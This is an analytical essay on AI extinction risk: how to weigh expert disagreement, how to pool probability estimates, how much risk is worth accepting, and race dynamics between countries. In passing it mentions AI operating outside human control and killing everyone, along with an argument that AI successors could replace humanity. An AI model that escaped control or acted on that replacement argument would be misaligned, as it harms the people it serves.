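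This is uncomfortably convenient for people with entrenched views. A skeptic who thinks the worriers are wrong about everything hardly has to change her view, while one who agrees with them on half the issues has to change it a lot. Elga replies that people rarely agree with their own side on every point, and that his view still requires far more deference than most of them show. Field's survey suggests the first point holds for AI, since many of his respondents held a mixture of optimistic and pessimistic beliefs. An official who has no opinion about how AI works can't use the exception, because she has no history of thinking that Rosa or Martin was wrong.

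### When one side has reasoned better

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal-weight view ignores what the evidence supports. In one example, two people with the same evidence give a claim probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, and the evidence supports 20. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 50. Kelly finds it implausible that the person who read the evidence correctly should move as far as the one who misread it. In a worse case, the evidence supports 30 percent, but one person says 70 and the other 90. They compare notes and settle on 80, which the equal-weight view then counts as reasonable, even though they got there by making similar mistakes. The same thing could happen among people who worry about AI risk, or among people who dismiss it.

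Kelly used to hold the purest form of the steadfast view, which says that someone who has judged the evidence correctly can stick to her opinion whatever a peer thinks. He now gives the example of a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues, who examine it independently and all reject it. Although the proof is sound, it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain. And if she should be less sure after the whole profession has rejected it, she should be at least a little less sure after the first colleague does. Kelly concludes that people should take account of both the original evidence and how others responded to it.

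If the evidence supports Martin's 0.1 percent, then on this view he should move up somewhat and Rosa should come down most of the way. If it supports 20 percent, he should do most of the moving. Kelly has no formula for how far each should move. He also accepts that good and bad reasoning can feel the same to the person doing it, so even if his view is correct, it may not help either of them find out who is being more reasonable.

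Kelly thinks other people's opinions should count for less when the original evidence is strong and for more when it is weak. A proof is about as strong as evidence gets, but the evidence about extinction from AI consists of disputed arguments, analogies, and experiments on systems much weaker than the ones people fear. So even on Kelly's view, Rosa and Martin should give considerable weight to each other's estimates. He thinks two people whose estimates differ slightly may both be reasonable and may both keep their estimates, but Rosa's and Martin's differ by a factor of two hundred. Christensen points out that even if the evidence permits a range of opinions, a very wide gap between two opinions is a sign that at least one of them falls outside that range.

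The equal-weight view also faces a problem when applied to itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, notes that not everyone believes it, so a philosopher who does should become less confident in it when she meets one who doesn't. According to *More Hope for Conciliationism*, views of this kind have had a largely negative reception. These criticisms don't help Martin much, since Kelly is one of the critics and would still have him revise his view.

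### Who is an expert on something that has never happened?

An outsider first has to decide whether Rosa and Martin are experts. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone who knows many more truths about a subject than most people do and can use that knowledge to answer new questions. He also recognizes a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and arguments thoroughly but may be wrong about the main questions. Many people are experts on AI extinction in the weaker sense, but nobody can show that they are experts in the stronger sense because nobody can check their answers yet.

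The subject also covers several fields. A machine learning researcher may understand how training shapes a model but not know whether an engineered disease could reach every inhabited island. An epidemiologist who can answer that may know nothing about training. Each could reasonably claim authority over one step in an argument for extinction, but the final probability depends on every step.

The outsider could try to settle the matter herself, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes this as extremely unpromising when experts conflict, because their training gives them a significant edge. That edge is probably smaller in AI risk than in medicine, but a beginner would still struggle to judge claims about how models acquire goals. Goldman therefore suggests judging the experts instead, and lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use.

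**Arguments.** A novice who can't check technical premises can notice whether one expert keeps answering objections while the other never does. Goldman warns that quick, polished replies may only show practice at debating. In the debate over AI risk, this test can expose people who haven't thought about the question, but it doesn't help a novice choose between the best-informed experts, who have usually heard the standard objections and still disagree.

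Most of the AI researchers surveyed put the risk well above zero, but the number of people who hold a view is good evidence only if they reached it independently. Goldman would not advise a novice to believe creationists just because they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

**Credentials.** Goldman treats degrees and professional standing as another form of agreement, because established experts give them to people who have mastered the methods those experts think fundamental. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun all have outstanding credentials in AI, yet their estimates of the risk run from below 0.01 percent to 20 percent. Their credentials show that they know how to build these systems, but there is no comparable qualification for predicting what the systems will do to humanity.

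**Interests.** Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38 percent of those sponsored by nonprofits and 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. People in AI have interests on both sides. An employee's shares could lose much of their value if governments halted development, and a safety researcher's career depends on there being a danger to work on. Considering interests is most useful when only one expert has a motive to mislead, or when someone speaks against her own interests. Evan Hubinger's warnings seem to go against his interests, unless critics are right that they are advertising.

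**Track record.** Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. Most people in 2001 couldn't predict whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. If it hasn't happened by 2100, that will favor Martin over Rosa by a factor of only about 1.25, because he gave that outcome a 99.9 percent chance and she gave it 80 percent, so a useful track record has to come from other questions.

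### How the tournament's forecasters have done

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included short-term questions as well as the ones about extinction, and in 2025 the institute scored the 38, out of 172, whose answers were known. They covered energy and weapons as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

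| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a broad exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but the average probabilities in each column favor them by only about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities would favor them by about 65 to 1, but that would require four independent tests. Improvements in the same kind of model lay behind all four results, so they are closer to a single surprise.

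The experts may also expect rapid change in their own fields. They were further off than the superforecasters about green technology, where progress was slow. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual forecaster was no more accurate than a simple forecast that nothing would change, or one that current trends would continue.

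The institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. This is weak evidence that accuracy and opinions about extinction are unrelated, because there were few questions and only some concerned AI. But for now, Martin can't cite the tournament's best forecasters in support of a lower estimate of extinction risk, nor can Rosa cite them in support of a higher one.

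Superforecasters have some reason to raise their estimates now that AI has advanced faster than they expected. Their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent. One of them might have reached that figure by assuming a 1 in 4 chance that dangerously powerful AI would exist in time to cause extinction by then. If she now thinks it certain to exist in time and changes nothing else, her estimate rises to about 1.5 percent, half the AI experts' median of 3 percent. If she had started from 1 in 10, it would rise to 3.8 percent. So a mistake about timing could explain some or all of the gap between the two groups, depending on assumptions that can't be inferred from the 0.38 percent figure alone.

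More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts a 9 percent chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The result will be useful evidence about the pace of AI, but much weaker evidence about whether people would survive it.

### Three ways to combine five estimates

An outsider who can't tell which expert to trust may prefer to combine their estimates into one. There is good evidence for doing this on ordinary questions. The institute found that the participants' median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, a large improvement. But the median is only one way to combine estimates, and for extinction the choice of method matters a great deal.

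Suppose five researchers put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 90 percent.

- **Median.** The middle estimate is 5 percent.
- **Arithmetic mean.** The five estimates add up to 116.1. Dividing by five gives 23 percent.
- **Geometric mean of odds.** First turn each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 9. Their product is about 0.0000012, and its fifth root is 0.065. Turning that back into a probability, 0.065/1.065, gives about 6 percent.

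The arithmetic mean makes sense if you think that one of the five estimates is right and each is equally likely to be the right one. The result then depends mostly on the highest estimate. The researcher at 90 percent contributes 18 of the mean's 23 percentage points, and without her the mean would be below 7 percent.

The geometric mean of the odds makes sense if you think all five are reading the same evidence and each gets the odds wrong by some factor, as often too high as too low. Multiplying the odds lets these errors cancel. But very low estimates can then lower the pooled estimate a lot. Going from 1 percent down to 0.1 percent changes the odds about tenfold, as much as going from 50 percent up to 91 percent. A single estimate of exactly zero, which some superforecasters gave, would make the pooled estimate zero whatever everyone else thought.

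The median suits someone who trusts researchers to judge whether the risk is high or low but not to put a sensible number on it. A single extreme estimate can't move it far, whether it comes from a crank or from a person with a very good reason for alarm. If the two most worried researchers both became certain of extinction, the median would still be 5 percent.

Each rule also has mathematical advantages and disadvantages. If all five researchers learned something that doubled their odds, the geometric mean of those odds would also double, as it should. The arithmetic mean would rise from 23 percent to only 28 percent, whereas doubling the odds of 23 percent gives 38 percent. But if each researcher divides existential catastrophe into extinction and survival without control, the arithmetic means for those two outcomes add up to the mean for catastrophe as a whole. The other rules don't guarantee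 this. No rule is correct for every purpose, so anyone who quotes a pooled figure should say which rule produced it.

| Estimates | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 5% | 23% | 6% |
| The lowest is one in a million instead of 0.1% | 5% | 23% | 2% |
| Four more people copy the 20% estimate | 20% | 22% | 11% |
| Four more people copy the 1% estimate | 1% | 13% | 3% |

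The last two rows show a problem with all three rules. The copycats have no new evidence, but they can move the median from 5 percent to 20 or to 1. According to Goldman, once one expert believes a claim, a second expert's agreement adds support only to the extent that the second expert is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. A guru's devoted follower is equally likely to agree either way, so his agreement adds no support. The same is true of a follower who agrees only 80 percent of the time, if he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong.

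A 5 percent risk is odds of 1 to 19. If an expert is three times as likely to warn of a danger when it is real as when it is not, her warning raises the odds to 3 to 19, or 14 percent. A second warning from an equally good expert who worked independently raises them to 9 to 19, or 32 percent. If he was only repeating hers, the figure stays at 14 percent. Averaging experts' estimates can therefore also move the figure too little. Two experts who each started at 5 percent and found separate evidence of this strength would both say 14 percent. Their average would also be 14 percent, although their combined evidence justifies 32 percent.

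Kelly illustrates the problem with an observation by the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Most Oxford-trained philosophers of Cohen's generation accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, and most of those who had studied at Harvard rejected it. Cohen thought the students had found their own teachers' reasons more persuasive because of who presented them. Teachers have probably influenced opinion about AI risk in the same way. Many worried researchers learned the arguments from Bostrom or Eliezer Yudkowsky, and skeptics have influential teachers too. The tournament's participants also saw earlier experts' estimates before they gave their own. Nobody knows how many of the opinions in the surveys of thousands of researchers are independent.

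### Keeping a range

A person could also give a range, saying that the risk is between 0.1 and 20 percent, instead of pooling the estimates into one number. Christensen notes that many philosophers think a range of probabilities is the right response when evidence is meager. Giving a range is more honest than giving a precise figure, but it doesn't settle what to do. With the values from the earlier brake example, 10 units of benefit against 100 of harm, building superintelligence has an expected value of 9.9 at the bottom of the range and −10 at the top.

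One cautious rule is to find each option's lowest expected value in the range, then choose the option whose lowest value is highest. Building could be worth as little as −10, so if stopping is worth 0 whatever the risk, stopping is the better option under this rule.

The trouble is that only the most pessimistic probability affects the result. A thousand experts at 0.1 percent and one at 20 would lead to the same decision as a thousand at 20 and one at 0.1. If the range went up only to 5 percent, the worst value of building would be 5 and the rule would favor building, so adding a single more pessimistic expert could reverse the policy. The rule could also favor building if halting carried up to a 15 percent chance of an equally terrible outcome, perhaps because a reckless rival carried on, since the worst value of halting would then be −15. Supporters can exclude cranks, but then they have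 to decide whose estimates to include, which keeping a range was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How far a skeptic has to move

Disagreement among informed people is a reason to be less confident in both very high and very low estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 90 percent, but sees a 1 in 4 chance that a colleague at 1 percent has the better estimate, should come down to about 68 percent. The effect on a skeptic is proportionally much larger. Suppose Martin puts the risk at 0.1 percent and Rosa puts it at 20 percent. If he thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that her estimate is right, and otherwise trusts his own, his figure should be 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 20, or about 2.1 percent, which is 21 times his original estimate. To stay below 1 percent, he has to be more than 95 percent sure that she is wrong, which is a lot of confidence when two careful people are judging something that has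 never happened.

Martin could object that he should instead give Rosa a weight of 10 percent on the odds scale, which would raise his estimate only to 0.17 percent. That would be reasonable if their estimates were slightly inaccurate measurements of the same quantity. But they disagree about questions such as whether advanced AI will have goals that conflict with ours, and if Rosa is right about that, the risk is far higher than Martin thinks. Averaging the probabilities fits this disagreement better, because even a modest chance that she is right accounts for most of the risk.

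A steadfast skeptic would answer that the same calculation could make him afraid of anything. If a preacher is 90 percent sure that the world will end by 2100, giving him a 1 in 10 chance of being right puts the risk at 9 percent. Martin gives the preacher almost no weight because his reasons are bad, and he thinks Rosa's reasons are bad too. He can add that her allies mostly learned those reasons from the same few people, so it shouldn't impress anyone that she has many allies. He might also refuse to give any number, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should, but then he would have to give up his own estimate of 0.1 percent.

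Martin is right about the preacher, since nobody can give serious weight to every prophecy. If he really has read the evidence correctly, then on Kelly's view he can stay fairly close to his original estimate. But he needs to say where Rosa's argument fails, as a biologist can with a creationist's, and his reply has to be good enough to make him nearly certain that her estimate is wrong. If it leaves even a 1 in 100 chance that her estimate is right, he should triple his own to 0.3 percent.

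## How much extinction risk is worth accepting

Even if Rosa and Martin agreed on the probability of extinction, they could disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence. Suppose both think building it carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. Martin expects the survivors' lives to be three times as good as they would otherwise be, because AI will cure most diseases and make everyone rich. Rosa expects them to be only 10 percent better. Martin should then want to build it, and Rosa should not.

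### The break-even rule

Let *V* be the value of the future without superintelligence, and *W* its value with superintelligence if people survive. Count extinction as zero. A risk *p* is then worth accepting if

(1 − *p*) × *W* > *V*, which means *p* < 1 − *V*/*W*.

| How good the future is if AI goes well, compared with no superintelligence | Highest risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 10 percent better | 9% |
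| 50 percent better | 33% |
| 3 times as good | 67% |
| 35 times as good | 97% |

The rule is crude, because it compares only building now with never building, and it counts only the people whose lives go into *V* and *W*. But it shows that we have to estimate how good the benefits would be before we can say how much risk is acceptable.

### What wealth and longer lives are worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to work out how much extinction risk is worth accepting. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, five times the long-run American rate, but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. People can switch it off whenever they like and keep the standard of living they have reached. Jones asks how long they should run it.

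Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Whether that risk is worth accepting depends on how much people value being alive. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. For them, a 1 percent chance of extinction is as bad as losing 6 percent of their consumption. That is less than the 10 percent gain, so they should run the AI. As they get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

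How soon that happens depends on the utility function, which converts consumption *c* into well-being. Jones uses

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*<sup>1−γ</sup>/(1 − γ),

where death counts as zero, the constant *ū* makes life better than death, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of *c*, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich people already are. If γ is 2 and today's average consumption counts as 1, the formula becomes 7 − 1/*c*. Well-being is then 6 today, and no amount of money can raise it above 7.

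| γ | Years to run the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the cost is 12 percent of consumption from the start, and nobody should run the AI at all. Jones made up both yearly risks to show how much the answer depends on the risk.

In a second model, he replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk and asks how large a risk people should accept to get the AI. Without the AI, consumption would still grow by 2 percent a year.

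| γ | 10 percent growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The break-even rule helps explain the middle row. Unlimited wealth raises well-being from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14 percent. But ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent at Jones's discount rate.

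Longer lives make a much bigger difference, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra dollar does. In the model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. After discounting, that makes the future a third more valuable, which would justify a 25 percent risk even if nobody got richer. So two economists who both put the risk at 10 percent and set γ at 2 could disagree about building AI because only one of them expects it to transform medicine.

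Even if a risk is worth accepting, it may be worth spending money to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build the AI. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

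Safety spending might not achieve much, however. In his main example, the risk over ten years is 1 percent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one full year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output each year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. When he varied the assumptions in ten million simulations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output, but in a third of them it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or the money would have done too little. Spending nothing would also be best if the risk in the main example were 0.1 percent.

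These sums are very large, and Jones has no data on how well such spending would work, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the amount. Someone who would accept a 29 percent risk in exchange for longer lives still has no reason to accept a 5 percent risk that could be cut cheaply to 3 percent.

### Risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues for accepting much larger risks, although his 2014 book made the extinction argument famous. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within several decades unless medicine improves radically.

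His simplest calculation applies the break-even rule to years of life. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years, or 35 times as long. Launching it would then increase life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 percent. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

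Bostrom doesn't say that governments should accept a 97 percent risk, and most people wouldn't accept one. He points out that few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, even though the bet leaves their life expectancy unchanged. People also tend to care less about the distant future, and with his 3 percent yearly discount rate, the same formula gives a limit of about 44 percent.

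So far the choice has been now or never. If safety research lowers the risk over time, people have to decide how long to wait, and Bostrom's model gives a simple test. The average person has about a 1 in 40 chance of dying in any given year, so waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by about as much. (Strictly, the 1 in 40 has to be multiplied by the chance of surviving the launch, since people who die waiting lose nothing if the launch would have killed them.) These are some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, without discounting:

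| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Each percentage is a share of the remaining risk, so a 10 percent fall reduces a 20 percent risk to 18 percent. In that column, everyone who waits launches at the same risk, about 19 percent. Below that level, waiting another year would save fewer people from AI than would die that year of cancer, heart disease and other causes.

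Bostrom suspects that safety research would go fastest just after someone builds AGI, when researchers can study the real system instead of its weaker predecessors. He therefore suggests moving quickly until that point and then pausing, usually for a few months to a few years. This plan depends on developers being able to stop when they are closest to superintelligence, and on medicine not improving much in the meantime. If people became confident that treatments due within five years would slow aging by 90 percent, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. MIRI's proposed treaty would allow specialized medical AI, which would remove much of his reason to hurry if it worked well enough.

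Jones also omits the option of waiting from his calculations, though he says it may be best to delay while the risk can still fall. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* (2024). He later found an error in his code, and in the corrected version, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

### When future generations count

Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are already alive. If future people count equally, ordinary deaths are a much weaker reason to hurry, because new generations replace the old ones. The main danger of waiting is then that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs that danger against the risk from AI.

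Suppose the danger from everything else is 0.1 percent a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its remaining level each year. People who care about humanity's whole future should then wait about 29 years, until the AI risk is just under 1 percent. On the same estimates, Bostrom's calculation for existing people gives a wait of eight months. In 2003, Bostrom himself argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity's survival more likely.

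Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. In this example, if the AI risk fell by only 1 percent a year, people should launch once it reached 9 percent, because waiting longer would expose them to more danger than it removed.

Jones finds that caring more about the future can either lower or raise the extinction risk worth accepting. If superintelligence brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as people discount the future less, because they put more weight on the future that extinction would destroy. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent. This is because Jones counts everyone alive in the future, and with a steady number of births, longer lives mean more people alive in every future century.

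This second result depends heavily on the choice being now or never. If people could get the same medical advances more safely in 2126, someone who didn't discount the future would lose very little by waiting. A person who cares about future generations should therefore accept a high risk only if she thinks that waiting won't reduce it much or that other dangers are nearly as bad.

### Is extinction worse than eight billion deaths?

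The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years.

A person who agrees with Parfit can add a loss *L* to the break-even rule to represent everything extinction destroys besides the lives of people now alive. The highest acceptable risk is then (*W* − *V*)/(*W* + *L*). If a good outcome would triple the value of existing people's lives (*V* = 1, *W* = 3), the limit is 67 percent when *L* is zero, 2 percent when *L* is 100, and 0.2 percent when *L* is 1,000. Jones leaves *L* out because he treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He notes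 that many people's instincts differ, and that following them would lower his limits.

In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objects that by Bostrom's reasoning, any earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. The same reader argues that existing people care about the future of humanity, so even an analysis limited to them should account for that. Another replies that people show little sign of caring strongly. They are having fewer children, and in a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked plainly, though more did when told that survival would lead to a wonderful future. Bostrom defends his approach as one part of a fuller moral view.

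People's concern for their descendants belongs in the calculation, but the calculation then needs a figure for how strong that concern is, and people's answers depend on how they are asked. A politician who cares mainly about people up to her grandchildren's generation would choose a fairly small *L*, while a follower of Parfit would choose an enormous one. They could agree on every fact about AI and still set limits on extinction risk that differ by a factor of hundreds.

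Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, thinks *L* may be close to zero even for people who care about the far future. AIs that killed everyone might go on to build a civilization themselves, with lives as rich as ours or richer, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to build one. For someone who wants as much well-being as possible, whoever has it, the loss would then be much smaller than Parfit feared. Barnett compares the change to one generation replacing another, and says that insisting on human successors favors our own species for no good reason. He agrees that the deaths of everyone now alive would be terrible. But those people would also gain the most from faster medical progress, so he thinks they should want to speed AI up unless the risk is fairly high.

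One reply is that the AIs might not be conscious, in which case a galaxy full of them would contain no well-being. Another is that AIs' willingness to kill eight billion people for their own ends suggests they place little value on anyone's well-being. Barnett answers that nobody knows what AI civilizations would be like, and that they could as easily be better than ours as worse.

If that were so, it would be a good reason not to assume the worst, but not a reason to hurry. People can study whether AIs are conscious and what they care about, and hand over the future later if the answers are reassuring, but they can't take it back once they are dead. Some of Barnett's critics accept the charge of favoritism and say they value human civilization for its own sake. A parent who prefers her own child to a cleverer stranger isn't making a mistake, though she would need another argument to persuade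 someone who doesn't share her preference.

### The limits security practitioners set

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked American security practitioners what risk would be acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. It invited 350 people, found through professional networks and other participants' suggestions, and offered them $150 to complete the survey. Of the 111 who finished, 87 percent had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. This was a convenience sample, so the percentages can't be applied to security officials in general, and the researchers warn that people with a particular interest in AI risk may be overrepresented.

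One question was about the highest risk of catastrophe society should tolerate to gain the wealth and power that come from leading in AI. Thirty-five percent of respondents set the limit below 1 percent. Another 26 percent set it at 5 percent or more, including 12 percent who would accept 20 percent or more. Almost a quarter said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

Respondents also estimated how likely a catastrophe was. Of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, 61 percent put the risk at or above their own limit, but only 45 percent put it above. The other 16 percent chose the same range for both answers, so they could include someone who expected a 2 percent risk and would accept 4 percent. The foreword describes the 61 percent as "a majority of respondents", but they were about 34 people, less than a third of the sample.

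The survey defined a catastrophe as AI killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Ten million deaths would be one of the worst disasters in history, but 799 of every 800 people would survive. A majority of respondents put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent, even though the median estimate of the chance that AI will be operating outside human control within ten years was 33 percent. Most respondents evidently think people could lose control of AI and survive. The 61 percent figure shows that some experienced officials think AI is too dangerous by their own standards, but it doesn't show that they think the risk of extinction is too high. It also doesn't show that they would stop, since what one country or company should do depends on how much its own actions would change the risk.

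### Three in a million

The survey's foreword compares its question to one that the physicist Arthur Compton faced in 1942. Compton was helping to run the American atomic bomb project when Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might ignite the whole atmosphere. In his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton recalled thinking it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him in 1959 and reported that he would have abandoned the project if the chance of this disaster had been greater than about three in a million.

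The number may be partly legend. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, later insisted that the reaction was impossible and that the physicists had never given it such a probability. Still, the limit is about 17,000 times stricter than accepting a 5 percent risk. Compton was also in a race, and he believed losing it could mean Nazi rule. To set a limit that low, he would have had to think extinction was more than 300,000 times as bad as the bomb was good.

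Compton's colleagues could meet a limit like his because they understood the physics and could calculate whether the air would burn. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence, so applying his limit today would amount to banning it until researchers understood AI far better.

Regulators also accept far less risk than the 10 percent chance of extinction that some people speak of casually. American and European aviation authorities expect any single failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one severely damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive says an industry should normally expose members of the public to a yearly risk of death of at most 1 in 10,000, and allows ten times as much for workers. The public limit amounts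 to a risk of about 0.1 percent over ten years, and Evan Hubinger's estimate for AI in the coming decade is more than a hundred times higher.

These limits don't prove that a 10 percent risk is too high, because the benefits of AI could be far greater than those of another power station. Surgeons routinely perform operations with risks that no aviation authority would tolerate. But surgeons get the patient's consent first, and the British limits are stricter for people who have not chosen the risk.

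### Who may accept the risk

A doctor may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would increase her life expectancy. One reader complains that Bostrom's paper leaves the decision to a planner who adds up everyone's years of life. Bostrom replies that he is only describing the trade-offs, whoever makes the decision. That is a fair defense of the calculation, but it means the calculation can't justify a company in going ahead.

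People also have good reasons to accept different levels of risk. If superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 10 years left could reasonably accept a risk of up to 67 percent, while someone with 60 years left should refuse anything above 25 percent. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. Häggström is 58, so he has more to gain from speed than most people, but in *full speed ahead* he calls the case for racing ahead under present conditions "abhorrent".

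Jones's first model shows a similar split between rich and poor. If γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 2 percent, then for someone who consumes half the average, the risk is as bad as losing 5 percent of a year's consumption, so 10 percent growth is worth it. For someone who consumes twice the average, it is as bad as losing 26 percent, so the same growth is not enough. The people who run AI companies are very rich, so by this reasoning they should be more cautious than almost anyone. But they could also gain profits and glory that nobody else would get. Binder warns that selfish actors should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be good for humanity, so giving them better safety techniques might not always make the world safer.

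Nobody can get eight billion people to agree to anything, and waiting also affects people who haven't agreed to it. A woman with a fatal illness might say that a ban on superintelligence denies her the only cure she could have lived to see. Her complaint deserves an answer, and governments that impose a ban should fund other medical research as generously as they can. But failing to save her is different from killing her neighbors while trying to save her. She may take an experimental drug that could kill her, but she may not put it in the town's water supply, even if it would probably make most people there healthier.

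If everyone must face the risk or nobody can, the closest substitute for individual consent is a public decision that the people at risk can influence and reverse. Democracies impose deadly risks on citizens who object, for example when they raise speed limits or go to war. A parliament that approved superintelligence after an open debate would have a much better claim to act for its citizens than a chief executive who built it because he thought his rivals were worse. But the parliament would have no authority over people in other countries, who would also die if it was wrong.

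## Whether a race can be slowed

A parliament can forbid superintelligence only in its own country, so even a government that thinks the risk is far too high may build it if it expects its rivals to. Axios called the leading American companies' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if they all slow down, but any company that slows down alone risks losing. Whether that description is right depends on how dangerous the players think AI is.

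### How beliefs about risk change the game

Suppose two countries each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back, and building it carries a probability *p* that everyone dies. Extinction is worth zero to both. These invented figures show what one country gets, depending on what its rival does:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 80 | 40(1 − *p*) |
| Build | 100(1 − *p*) | 60(1 − *p*) |

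If the rival builds, this country does better by building too, since 60 is more than 40 and the risk is the same either way. If the rival holds back, building is better only when 100(1 − *p*) is more than 80, that is, when the risk is below 20 percent.

When the risk is below 20 percent, each country therefore builds regardless of what the other does. At 10 percent, each ends up with 54, although each could have had 80. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone can't solve it because each side gains by breaking them.

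Above a 20 percent risk, a country does better by holding back if its rival also holds back. At 30 percent, for example, building alone gets it only 70, while holding back gets it 80. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will hold back if it trusts the other to. A race is still possible, since a country that expects its rival to build does better by building too. At a 30 percent risk, it should hold back only if it is at least 58 percent sure that its rival will. At a 50 percent risk, being 25 percent sure is enough.

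Suppose the countries disagree, with Country A putting the risk at 30 percent and Country B at 5 percent. B expects a payoff of 95 from building alone and 80 from mutual restraint, so it builds. A then expects 28 if it holds back and 42 if it builds, so it builds too. If B shared A's belief, both could hold back and neither would have a reason to go first, so the disagreement alone causes the race. A mistaken belief about the other side can also cause one. If both countries put the risk at 30 percent but each thinks the other puts it at 5 percent, they will still race. A government that hides its fears to look strong may therefore provoke a race it wants to avoid.

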